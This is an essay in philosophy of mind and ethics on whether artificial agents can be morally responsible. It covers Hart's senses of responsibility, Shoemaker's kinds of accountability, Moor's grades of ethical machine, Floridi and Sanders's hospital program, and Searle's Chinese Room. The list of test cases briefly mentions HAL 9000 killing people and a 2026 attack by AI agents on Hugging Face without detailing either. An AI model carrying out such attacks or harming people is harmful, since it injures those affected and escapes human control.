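# When would an artificial agent be morally responsible?

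## What it means to be a morally responsible agent

An agent is morally responsible for its conduct when it is related to that conduct in a way that makes praise or blame appropriate. Philosophers have studied moral responsibility almost entirely in humans. Whether a machine could be morally responsible is a newer question, and people who argue about it take most of their concepts from the work on humans.

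Suppose four people arrive at a hospital with the same cut on the head. A branch fell on the first. A dog chasing a ball knocked the second into the kerb. A five-year-old threw a stone at the third because he wanted her place on the swing. A man threw a stone at the fourth in a quarrel over a parking space.

Causing harm, acting, acting wrongly and being blameworthy are four different things. The branch, the dog, the boy and the man each caused an injury, but the branch did nothing more. The dog acted, because it was chasing the ball and would have run elsewhere had the ball gone elsewhere, but few people would say it did wrong. The boy did do something wrong, and a parent will tell him so, but most people would not blame him in the way they blame the man, who knew that a stone could injure someone's head, could have chosen not to throw it, and threw it anyway.

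According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, to judge a person responsible is, roughly, to credit her with certain powers and capacities and to see her behaviour as an exercise of them. On the usual view, normal adults have these powers, while animals, very young children and people with severe dementia do not. Philosophers disagree about which powers responsibility requires, and most of the dispute about whether machines can be responsible comes from that disagreement.

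### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An *agent*, in the minimal sense this debate requires, is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. A dog is an agent in this sense, and so is a good deal of software. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, counts as AI any artificial computational system that shows complex behaviour conducive to reaching goals. Most AI systems that act on their surroundings are therefore agents almost by definition.

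A *moral agent* is an agent whose conduct others can judge right or wrong as its own. Most authors add that a moral agent can be responsible for that conduct, but some, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, deny this. The boy with the stone shows why being a moral agent might differ from being responsible, since his throw was wrong and it was his own, yet he doesn't seem to deserve full blame. It is therefore worth reserving the term *morally responsible agent* for an agent that can deserve praise or blame.

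A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong. A dog is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Someone who kicks a dog wrongs it, whereas someone who kicks a branch wrongs at most the branch's owner. It is much less clear whether anything could be a moral agent without being a moral patient, though an artificial system is the obvious candidate.

### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" causes trouble because it has several senses. In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah Johnson quotes in *Responsibility*. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he held the winter storms responsible. Doctors thought he was sane and therefore responsible for his actions. The courts found him responsible for negligence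 and for the loss of life and property.

Hart drew four senses out of this:

- *Role-responsibility* consists of the duties that come with a position, such as captain or parent.
- *Causal responsibility* is a matter of having brought something about. Storms can have it.
- *Liability-responsibility* settles who must pay, make amends or face a penalty.
- *Capacity-responsibility* is the set of psychological abilities that someone needs before blame makes sense at all.

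Johnson explains blameworthiness in terms of these concepts. A person is typically to blame when she had the capacity, did something she should not have done (or failed in a duty), and thereby caused harm. Her example is a bank's night guard who forgets to check a door and so lets a burglar in. Other writers distinguish more concepts of responsibility than Hart's four. Vincent (2010), for example, distinguishes six in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*.

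Two of Hart's senses of responsibility are easy to apply to machines, since a computer can clearly cause harm and a legislature can attach liability to whomever it likes. Role-responsibility is less clear. An autopilot has a job, but whether it has duties or only a function depends on what else is true of it. The main dispute is about capacity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* breaks into three abilities, namely to understand what the relevant norms require, to reason about what to do in light of them, and to control one's conduct accordingly. The question of guilt or innocence does not apply to a system without these abilities.

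### Control and knowledge

A sane adult who has the capacities for moral responsibility can still be blameless for a particular act. Philosophers usually state two conditions for being responsible on a given occasion, control and knowledge. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, illustrates both with a guest who breaks a Ming vase while walking down a hall. If a child came rushing along and knocked him into it, he lacked control. If the owner had just put it behind a door that he opened, he did not know it was there and had no reason to. In both cases he caused the breakage but is not to blame for it. Not knowing is not always an excuse, though, because a guest who should have looked can be at fault for not looking.

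The same pair also describes the kind of being that can meet the conditions. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) traces to Aristotle the idea, central to Hart's work, that responsibility requires a cognitive capacity to understand the considerations that bear on an action and a volitional capacity to direct one's own behaviour. Having these capacities is easy to confuse with meeting the conditions on a particular occasion. A machine might fail to be responsible because it lacks the capacities, or because it had bad information when it acted.

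Philosophers have long disagreed about how much control responsibility requires. If everything that happens follows from the past and the laws of nature, then the man with the stone could not, in one sense, have done otherwise. Incompatibilists conclude that he was not free and, on the usual assumption that responsibility requires free will, not responsible. Compatibilists reply that it is enough that he did what he chose to do. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt gave an example that supports the compatibilist view. Jones decides to do something for his own reasons. Unknown to him, Black is ready to interfere with his deliberation if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted for his own reasons. Critics answer that Jones did have an alternative, since he could at least have shown some sign of wavering.

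Many philosophers think people are responsible even if their actions are determined, so the fact that a computer does only what its program and inputs determine does not settle whether it could be responsible. The source of its goals is a better reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who acts on desires instilled by brainwashing acts as he chooses, but his responsibility is still in doubt. A programmed system looks closer to that person than to someone whose desires are his own.

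### Reactive attitudes and three kinds of responsibility

Early in the twentieth century, some philosophers gave a much less demanding account. Moritz Schlick held that the person responsible for an act is the one whose motives reward or punishment should influence, so a responsible agent is simply one whose behaviour can be shaped in this way. The problem is that this seems to make dogs responsible agents, and perhaps also any software that learns from a reward signal. R. Jay Wallace objected that a later theory of this type, J. J. C. Smart's, leaves out the attitude involved in blame, which is directed at a particular wrongdoer for something already done.

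P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment", from the early 1960s, put the *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt, at the centre of moral responsibility. People have these attitudes because they care whether others act towards them with good or ill will. Someone can be furious with a falling branch, but it would be a mistake to resent it. Philosophers still disagree about whether these attitudes make a person responsible or are only responses to the fact that the person is responsible.

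David Shoemaker starts from Strawson and argues that "ill will" covers several things. He distinguished three kinds of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) and developed them in his 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, which Talbert (2016) reviews. Three remarks to the man in the car park show the differences.

Suppose a man throws something at a woman. Calling him vicious is a judgment of his character and concerns *attributability*, a kind of responsibility that requires him to have cares and commitments that his conduct can express. The fitting responses to character are admiration and disdain. Asking him why he threw it instead of walking away is a demand for his reasons and concerns *answerability*, which requires him to be able to weigh the reasons for throwing it against the reasons for walking away. Asking "How could you do that to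 her?" expresses anger at how he regarded her and concerns *accountability*, the kind of responsibility that makes blame and sanction appropriate. On Shoemaker's view, a person who is angry in this way is demanding that the man take up the woman's point of view, so the anger fits only someone capable of a form of empathy.

A person can have one kind of responsibility without another. Shoemaker thinks that psychopaths deserve disdain for their cruelty but are not accountable for it, because they cannot take up the demand for acknowledgement that people express through anger. Talbert doubts this, because people stay angry with the dead, who will never acknowledge anything, and with committed torturers from whom they expect no acknowledgement. Perhaps one kind of blame requires only that an intelligent being has treated someone with unjustifiable cruelty, which would be a far easier condition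 for a machine to meet than Shoemaker's.

Smith (2012), in a reply to Shoemaker, rejects this division and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In her view, people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgments about reasons. It makes no sense to demand that someone justify their height, because height doesn't reflect such judgments. Accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to another person. Smith and Shoemaker disagree, for example, about a mother who still loves her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks this love belongs to her even though she has no reasons to give for it. Smith thinks she has reasons in their shared history, and points out that a mother who gave the boy up at birth would presumably not feel the same. Smith admits that she knows no way to settle the disagreement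 rationally.

The dispute about machines mainly concerns answerability and accountability. If Shoemaker is right, it might be appropriate to demand reasons from an artificial system but not to be angry at it. If Smith is right, the only question is whether the system makes judgments about reasons that it could intelligibly have to defend. Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* (2021), thinks that present robots fail even this test. He endorses the remark that an obedient child is not yet responsible until she begins to use her own judgment, and that a well-trained animal never will be, and he groups complicated robots with them.

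### Necessary, sufficient, and how much

A condition is *necessary* for responsibility if nothing can be responsible without it, and *sufficient* if everything that meets it is responsible. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for a fire but not sufficient. Duff argues that a driver can properly be blamed for hitting a parked car only if he must answer for it, but that this is not sufficient for blame, because he may have a good answer, such as that a boy ran into the road.

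The distinction between necessary and sufficient conditions determines what a thought experiment can prove. One convincing example of a responsible agent without consciousness would refute the claim that consciousness is necessary for responsibility, but refuting the claim that moral competence is sufficient requires an example of an agent that is morally competent and not responsible. Neither example would refute the other claim. Many arguments about machines go wrong here, usually because they show that a system lacks something people have but rely on an undefended assumption that responsibility requires it.

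Most of the candidate capacities come in degrees, but being a responsible agent seems to be a status that one either has or lacks. Similarly, driving skill varies continuously, but a person either holds a licence or does not. The boy will understand more about stones and other people at seven than at five, and more again at twelve, and at some point the adults around him will begin to hold him to account. The level of a capacity at which someone becomes a responsible agent is a *threshold*, and it may be vague. Blame can still be heavier or lighter for agents above it.

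### Moor's four grades of ethical machine

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), by the Dartmouth College philosopher James Moor, shows how broadly the phrase "ethical agent" can be used. It sets out a scale that Moor first proposed in 2006.

The lowest of Moor's categories is *ethical impact agents*, whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. Examples are a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of child riders. *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design, such as a cash machine that gives out the right sum or an aircraft warning device that alerts the pilot when the ground is near. *Explicit ethical agents* can identify and process ethical information across a variety of situations and find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. Moor's examples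 came from fiction, chiefly Isaac Asimov's robots with their three laws. *Full ethical agents*, of which normal adult humans are the standard example, can do all this and also have consciousness, intentionality (their thoughts are about things) and free will.

*Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) concedes that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only one of degree. *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (Wandmacher, 2016) objects instead that the weaker "ethical agents" on the scale are not agents at all. That seems right at least for the watch, since it pursues no goal.

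Moor recommended the explicit agent as the target for research. He doubted that doing ethics well requires consciousness, since a chess program plays good chess without it. The analogy shows that a system might make good moral decisions without experiencing anything, but not that it would deserve blame for a bad one. Moor did not claim that it would, and suggested treating a faulty ethical robot as the cause of the harm and repairing it. In 2009 he could still call the explicit agent futuristic. Language models now write moral justifications on request, so the argument about responsibility depends more than it did then on the difference between explicit and full agents.

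### Moral and legal responsibility

Legal responsibility does not settle moral responsibility, because a person can have either one without the other. Some crimes require more than carelessness. Under the English statute that Duff cites, a guest who breaks a vase through inattention may be morally to blame without being guilty of a crime. Strict liability, however, requires no fault, so a man can be guilty of being "found drunk in any highway" even when the police have carried him there. Duff calls that unjust because a conviction condemns as well as punishes, and nobody deserves condemnation for what he could not help.

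Civil liability often does not imply blame. In Johnson's example, a company may have to pay for a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. So whether the law makes a robot liable for damage does not establish whether the robot can deserve blame.

### Nine tests

Each of the following cases isolates one of the candidate conditions, or a closely linked pair, except the last, which brings them together.

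1. A hospital program with no mental states tests whether a moral agent needs a mind at all.
2. The Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for handling characters he cannot read, tests understanding. It also raises the question of "strong AI", Searle's name for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind.
3. The sign-using agent of Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby tests skill with signs, the ability to make a word or gesture stand for something for others in a community.
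4. Language models test whether a system must mean what it says and give reasons that are its own.
5. The moral Turing test concerns moral competence, and how much of it is enough.
6. HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, tests intention and control in an agent that other people programmed.
7. The moral zombie, which behaves like a person and experiences nothing, tests consciousness. So does the corporation.
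8. The autonomous weapon tests whether a responsible agent must be able to suffer punishment.
9. The 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tests how the conditions apply to systems that exist.

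## A hospital program: moral agency without a mind

Most arguments about moral machines start by asking whether a machine could have a mind. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) tried to avoid that question by defending what they called "mind-less morality", the view that a program can be a moral agent even if it has no mental states, free will or responsibility for what it does.

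Their central example takes place in a hospital. Someone watches two agents, H and W, through a security camera. Each records data about a patient's health, makes decisions that change the temperature around her, and revises its procedures according to which treatments have worked. Suppose that H kills a patient and W cures one. One of the two is a human being and the other is a program, but the viewer can't tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that if he counts the human as a moral agent, he has to count the program as one too. (The letters presumably stand for "human" and "webbot", their word for a program that does jobs such as filtering email. If so, the killer is the human.)

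### Levels of abstraction

The argument depends on what the camera shows. A *level of abstraction* is a set of *observables*, each of which is a variable together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. Floridi gives the example of three people talking about what is probably a car. A collector mentions its single owner and its anti-theft device, a mechanic mentions the replacement engine and the new paint, and an economist mentions the price of spare parts. They don't contradict each other, because each has picked different observables.

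Floridi and Sanders think we can't say whether something is an agent until we have fixed the observables. Some choices are better than others, since one level can be more informative or fit the data better. At a very coarse level, where an agent is anything that affects its surroundings, a man and an earthquake are both agents. They add three criteria to exclude earthquakes.

- *Interactivity* means that the system and its surroundings act on each other. H and W take in data about the patient and alter the conditions she lies in.
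- *Autonomy* means that the system can change its own state without an outside stimulus. H and W can each come to a new decision by drawing on information they already hold.
- *Adaptability* means that experience can change the rules by which the system changes state. H and W modify a procedure after it has failed.

An ordinary hospital thermostat is not an agent, even if it monitors the patients as well as the air, because it only reacts. It would be an agent if it could also change its state unprompted and revise its own criteria for turning on the heating.

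Whether a system meets the criteria for agency depends on the level at which it is observed. In 1961 Donald Michie described Menace, a machine made of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 positions has its own box, containing coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator chooses each move by drawing a bead at random. After a loss he removes the beads he drew, and after a draw or a win he adds more of the same colours. An observer sees no learning in a single game, but over a long tournament sees Menace improve until it never loses. At that level it is adaptive and therefore an agent. An observer who can see inside the boxes finds a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace is not adaptive and therefore not an agent.

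So whether a program is an agent can depend on whether the observer can read its code. Floridi and Sanders accept this and think the user's view, with the code hidden, is the right one for most commercial software. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects that the designer's view matters too. If a table that the program cannot modify controls everything it does, the designer can see this even when the user can't. The program is then not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour.

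But a visible mechanism can't be enough to disqualify a system from moral agency, because an observer who looked closely enough at a human body would also find only mechanical operations. We would need another reason to prefer the designer's view, and the obvious one is that a person wrote the table.

Language models raise the same difficulty. A user who corrects a chatbot sees it behave differently for the rest of the conversation, which looks like adaptability. An engineer may see only fixed numerical weights applied to a longer text. On Floridi and Sanders's account, both descriptions are correct, and the user's is enough for the chatbot to count as an agent.

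### Good and evil as a threshold

An action is open to moral assessment if it can cause moral good or evil, and a moral agent is any agent capable of such an action. H and W can kill or cure, so both qualify. The argument depends heavily on this definition, and anyone who thinks moral agency requires more than the power to do good or harm will reject the argument here.

Floridi and Sanders then define good and evil agents mathematically. A *threshold function* combines the values of all the observables into a single value. People agree in advance on a maximum for this value, called the *tolerance*. An agent is morally good if all its actions keep the value within the tolerance, and evil if any action pushes it above the tolerance.

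To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the observables are a patient's temperature, which should be 37°C, and her blood oxygen, which should be 97%. Each half-degree of error in temperature counts as one unit, as does each two percentage points of error in blood oxygen. The function is the straight-line distance from the desired state, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, and the hospital sets the tolerance at 2. If the program's treatment leaves the patient at 37.5°C and 95%, each measure is off by one unit and the function returns √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, which is acceptable. If it leaves her at 38.5°C and 89%, the errors are three and four units and the function returns √(3² + 4²) = 5. This exceeds the tolerance, so the program is evil, regardless of how many other patients it has cured.

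If the hospital had set the tolerance at 5, the same program with the same record would have been good. The function can be exact, but people set the tolerance by ethical judgment, as Floridi and Sanders acknowledge. For an email filter, they suggest a maximum percentage of wrongly sorted messages. For human beings, they doubt that anyone can measure all the relevant variables, and they expect people to rely mostly on consensus.

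It is hard to see how this definition distinguishes an evil program from a defective one. One of their examples, which they admit is a little contrived, is a commercial game with something like Menace inside it. The software behaves unethically if it still loses after a sufficient learning period, because customers who win too easily may stop buying the game. Most people would call that a bad product. The threshold also measures how well an agent behaves rather than whether it is morally competent, and a very simple device could stay within it forever.

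### Accountable but not responsible

The argument doesn't imply that the program is blameworthy, and it isn't meant to. In *Artificial Agents and Their Moral Nature*, a reworked version of the argument, Floridi (2021) agrees that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent. In his terms, an agent is *accountable* for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome and the outcome is morally good or bad. To be *responsible*, it must also have the right intentional states, such as meaning to do what it did. The hospital program could be accountable for a death without being responsible for it.

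Floridi and Sanders's "accountability" requires only that the agent be the source of something good or bad. It is nearly the opposite of Shoemaker's "accountability", the kind of responsibility that makes blame appropriate. It is much closer to Hart's causal responsibility, restricted to agents and to outcomes that matter morally.

Floridi supports the distinction with three examples. Parents morally evaluate young children's actions before the children are responsible for anything. A search-and-rescue dog saves a life, though it treats the search as a game. Oedipus kills his father and marries his mother despite trying to avoid both.

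Oedipus is the weakest of these examples. He is a normal adult who lacked a crucial piece of information, so he could be responsible for his acts but had an excuse in this case. His case shows that a moral agent can fail to be responsible for a particular act, whereas the hospital program is supposed to be a moral agent that could not be responsible for any act. The children are better examples, but they will grow up, and this may be why adults bother to evaluate them. Many people would say that the dog did something good without being a moral agent.

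Instead of blame, Floridi proposes a scale of censure for harmful programs, modelled on the one for humans. People could modify the program, disconnect it, or delete it without a backup. He compares this to building higher banks along a river that floods, which nobody thinks of as punishing the river. He notes that antivirus software already offers similar options for infected files.

Another argument for leaving mental states out is that nobody can look directly into another agent's mind, so an assessment should rest on what people can observe. But being hard to observe doesn't make something irrelevant. Juries can't observe intentions either, and they still have to decide whether a defendant meant to kill, which they infer from what he said and did.

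### Sullins's three questions

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on Floridi and Sanders but requires more for moral agency. He argues that a robot is a moral agent, whether or not it is a person, if at a reasonable level of abstraction it is significantly autonomous, its behaviour is intentional, and it is in a position of responsibility.

He makes each condition fairly easy to meet. He uses "autonomous" in the engineering sense, to mean that nobody else is directly controlling the machine. A remotely operated drone doesn't qualify, but a robot vacuum cleaner that chooses its own route across a floor has at least a little autonomy. He counts behaviour as intentional if it is so complex that people have to explain it by a disposition or intention to do good or harm. A robot is in a position of responsibility if people can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming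 that it has a duty to someone. His example is a robot nurse that people can understand only by assuming it believes it must care for its patients. The belief can be "merely apparent", as long as it guides how the machine deals with moral problems.

Sullins compares robots with guide dogs. People have bred and trained dogs for human purposes for thousands of years, so he is willing to call a guide dog a technology. When a guide dog leads a blind person safely across a road, people praise the trainer for her skill and sacrifice, and they praise the dog too. Nobody divides praise this way for a good hammer. He suggests a dog has wants of its own and enough autonomy to give it a claim to moral rights and perhaps some "meagre" moral responsibilities. In 2006 he thought no robot was as cognitively capable as a guide dog, but some already had more in common with a guide dog than with a hammer.

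The comparison shows that a trained agent can share credit with its trainer, but not that a robot deserves any credit. The dog wants things and probably feels something when its owner praises it, which may be why the praise seems appropriate. A robot that met all three of Sullins's conditions might not want or feel anything.

His proposal goes further than Floridi and Sanders's, because he says that robots which satisfy it will have responsibilities as well as rights. Settling for apparent beliefs causes trouble here. A hospital could assign a robot the role of nurse, and staff might find it natural to say that the robot thinks it has a duty to the man in bed four. That would be good evidence of a belief if they had no better explanation, but an engineer who knew how the system worked might have one. Sullins did not think any available robot met his standard. For less capable machines, such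 as those used in policing or war, he assigned most of the praise or blame to owners and operators, as with guard dogs.

### The makers' intentions

Deborah Johnson thinks proposals of this kind go wrong as soon as they consider the machine by itself. *Computer systems* (2006) starts from a standard account of action, in which an agent's beliefs, desires and intention to act cause an outward event, such as a bodily movement, that affects someone who can be helped or harmed. The hospital program fits nearly all of this account, since changes inside it cause a signal to the heater, which affects the patient. In Johnson's view, however, the program lacks the mental states. She adds that even if its internal states were described as mental, it would have no intention to act, because such intentions arise from an agent's freedom.

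Johnson doesn't think the program is morally neutral, as a landslide is, because people created it on purpose and their intentions shape what it does when a nurse switches it on for purposes of her own. The designer, the program and the user all contribute to the resulting action, and Johnson wants all three to be open to moral evaluation. She therefore counts computer systems as moral entities but not moral agents. She also argues that a level of abstraction is irrelevant to whether a machine is a moral agent if it separates the machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it, as the security camera in the hospital does.

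Johnson returned to the subject with Miller in *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008), a direct response to Floridi and Sanders. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He allows that a machine may choose its actions, but thinks it has an excuse because its designers determined the beliefs and desires on which it bases the choice.

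One reply is that the makers may not have intended the harm. Teams write software, managers change the specification, testers miss things, and much of the code comes from elsewhere. A program that learns can also develop behaviour that nobody planned. If the hospital program comes to favour a dangerous treatment because of a coincidence among its earlier patients, no designer intended that treatment. Johnson can answer that the designers intended the program to learn and the hospital intended to use it. That may well make them negligent, but it doesn't mean that any of them intended the dangerous treatment.

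Sullins replies that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry shape human choices too, so if such influences ruled out moral agency, people would not be moral agents either. He makes this point about PERI, a laboratory robot that Selmer Bringsjord used to argue against robot moral agency. PERI either holds on to a globe, which stands for doing right, or drops it, which stands for doing wrong. Its program determines which, and adding a random element would only replace the programmer's choice with chance. Sullins's reply is a good answer to the claim that being programmed is enough to rule out moral agency, but it doesn't show that PERI has intentions, which is what Johnson denies.

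The other half of the objection is that an agent that can't be responsible isn't a *moral* agent in any meaningful sense. Floridi calls this a "juridical fallacy", because it treats every moral evaluation as a kind of trial. He is right that people can judge that something bad happened, trace it to a program and fix the program without blaming it. But Johnson can accept this, since she also wants to evaluate the program morally, and Floridi agrees with her that nobody should blame it. Much of their remaining disagreement is about what should be called a "moral agent".

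The practical disagreement is about when an inquiry should stop. Floridi sees an advantage of his view in that people no longer have to keep searching for a responsible individual whenever something evil happens. Sometimes no individual is responsible, and people who keep searching end up blaming a scapegoat. But sometimes one is, such as a manager who skipped the testing, and a hospital that announced it had censured its software would help him escape blame. Finding the program accountable is no reason to stop looking for people who are responsible.

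### From accountability to blame

Suppose the camera shows H and W each giving a patient the same fatal dose. H is a nurse who stands to inherit the patient's house, and W is a program that has drawn a false conclusion from its records. Any threshold function defined on the patients' health returns the same value for both, yet the hospital would call the police about H and take W out of service. H is blameworthy because of her motive, which is left out at the level of abstraction where both count as moral agents.

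Floridi and Sanders can accept this because they separate morality from responsibility. Their case is therefore no evidence that an agent could be *responsible* without a mind. It does support the more modest claim that there can be something to correct even when no one is to blame.

Their account leaves open which intentional states moral agency requires. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* would also require consciousness, on the ground that praise and censure make sense only for beings that can feel pride or shame. Their account also leaves open whether a program could have intentional states at all. If running a suitable program were enough to have beliefs and intentions, a successor to W might meet the condition that W fails, and the hospital would have to ask why the successor gave the dose.

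## The Chinese Room: does moral agency require strong AI?

A hospital that asks why a program gave a fatal dose assumes that the program could have had a reason. To have one, the program would need to understand, at least to some degree, what a patient, a dose and a death are. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that no computer understands anything merely because it runs the right program. He was not writing about ethics, but anyone who accepts his argument and thinks responsibility requires understanding could easily conclude that no program could be to blame for anything.

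In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished two views of AI. According to *weak AI*, computers are useful tools for studying the mind because they let researchers state and test hypotheses precisely. According to *strong AI*, a computer with the right program literally has a mind. On this view, the computer understands things, and its program also explains how people understand them. Searle did not object to weak AI.

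Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people answer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI took this to mean that the program understood the story.

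### Inside the room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room. People outside give him Chinese writing and a set of rules in English, which he understands.

1. They hand him a first batch of Chinese symbols. They call it a "script", but he doesn't know this, and to him it is a pile of squiggles.
2. They hand him a second batch, which they call a "story", with rules for matching its symbols to those in the script. The rules identify each symbol only by its shape.
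3. They hand him a third batch, which they call "questions", with rules that tell him which shapes to give back in response to which shapes.
4. He gives back the symbols that the rules specify. The people outside call these "answers", and they call the rules the "program".

Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside could tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. Both sets of answers are equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so Searle concludes that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either.

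We can easily turn the Chinese Room into a moral case. Suppose a mother passes a note into the room asking, in Chinese, whether she can safely give her feverish child the whole bottle of medicine. The man looks up the shapes and hands back the symbol for "yes", and the child dies. He helped cause a death, but he didn't know there was a child or a bottle, or that anyone had asked him anything. We might blame him for agreeing to hand out messages he couldn't read, but not for giving lethal advice.

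### Syntax, semantics and intentionality

Searle later gave a more general version of the argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out as three premises and a conclusion.

- Programs are purely *syntactic*, meaning that they specify operations on symbols by their form alone.
- Human minds have *semantic* content, meaning that their thoughts are about things.
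- Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantic content nor suffices for it.
- Therefore programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor suffice for them.

The Chinese Room is supposed to support the claim that syntax does not suffice for semantics, since the man in the room has all the syntax but doesn't understand what the symbols mean.

Critics object that a running computer is more than syntax, because it is a physical machine in which some events cause others. David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle replies to this kind of objection that any powers of a particular machine do not belong to the program, because someone could run the same program on water pipes, or on stones and a roll of toilet paper. The parody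 may help him, since following the recipe with sand does not produce a cake. He and his critics disagree about whether understanding is like a cake, which needs the right ingredients, or like chess, which people can play with bottle tops. Searle points out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet, and he thinks understanding also needs the right ingredients.

Searle distinguishes two kinds of *intentionality*, the property of being about something. The word "eggs" on a shopping list has *derived intentionality*, since it is about eggs only because people use and read it that way. The shopper's desire for eggs has *original intentionality*, since it is about eggs whether or not anyone interprets it. Searle thinks computers have only derived intentionality. If someone types "2 plus 2", the computer prints "4", but the "4" means four only to the people using it.

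This matters for responsibility because acting for a reason involves having states that are about one's situation. Suppose the hospital program contains a record that the patient is too cold. If the record is about her only in the way her bedside chart is, it may help an engineer explain why the program gave the dose, but it was not the program's own reason for giving it.

Some philosophers reject Searle's distinction or draw it elsewhere. Daniel Dennett thinks that all intentionality is derived, including that of human beliefs, and that we attribute beliefs to people and machines alike because doing so helps us predict their behavior. Fred Dretske thought that real content requires the right kind of history, involving natural selection or learning. His view excludes most machines built so far, but apparently not one that acquired its internal states by learning. Both views bear on the further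 dispute over whether the words of today's language models mean anything.

### Three replies to Searle

The most common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, and that the man is only one part of it, along with the rules, the stored symbols and his scratch paper. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

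This answer assumes that any understanding inside the man would have to be his. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies will reflect whatever memories and opinions the programmers put in the database, not Searle's own height or breakfast. David Cole argues that if running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, it belongs to a distinct person, and Searle's ignorance is not evidence about that person. The mathematician Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that such an understanding could exist alongside the man's mind without affecting it. Cole's point reveals a gap in Searle's argument, but it doesn't establish that a second mind exists.

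The argument has the same gap when applied to moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Searle in the head of a giant robot, obliviously following his notebooks while the robot smashes much of Tokyo. He isn't guilty of the destruction, because he isn't the agent who commits it, but it doesn't follow that there is no such agent. Likewise, the innocence of the man who handed out the medical advice doesn't prove that nothing in the room understood the advice.

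Other critics concede that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but propose putting it in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that it can learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them. Searle answers that this only adds more symbols. If he were inside the robot, some of the symbols he received would come from a camera and some of those he handed out would move the arms, but he wouldn't know that. He also notes that these critics have given up the claim that thinking is only manipulating symbols.

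The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that even if a man in a robot's head is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world, another kind could be right. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) describes one that might be. On its account, words get their meanings from their place in a network that links them to what a speaker detects, to other words and to what the speaker does next. A robot like C3PO from *Star Wars* would then mean what it said if it said "I am in the sick bay" when it was there and went there after saying it would. It could feel nothing and still mean what it said, although it wouldn't fully understand "pain". This account seems to me the most persuasive reply, because it at least explains how "hamburger" could come to be about hamburgers. But if a program needs a body to understand anything, the program alone isn't enough,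 so the reply doesn't defend strong AI as Searle defined it.

In the brain-simulator reply, a program reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads a story. If she understands the story, the argument goes, so must the computer. Searle replaces the computer with a man who turns valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, so the program must have copied the pattern of the firings without their power to produce a mind. His evidence is weaker than in the original room, where he could be fairly confident that he himself didn't understand Chinese. His verdict on the pipes rests on how absurd it sounds to say that they understand it.

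Other philosophers have tried to test this verdict by imagining that surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. She goes on talking as before. If the chips lack whatever power neurons have, then at some stage she stops meaning what she says, even though nobody, perhaps including her, can detect the change. If she then robbed a bank, and could explain how she had planned it and why she knew it was wrong, it would be strange to acquit her because of the chips. That is also an intuition, and Searle could say that we would be mistaken about her.

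### From understanding to responsibility

The argument that connects the room to moral responsibility usually stays implicit. Written out, it goes like this:

1. An agent can be morally responsible only if it is able to grasp what it is doing and why that might be wrong.
2. Grasping these things requires understanding.
3. Running a program is never sufficient, by itself, for understanding.
4. Therefore running a program is never sufficient, by itself, for being morally responsible.

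The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

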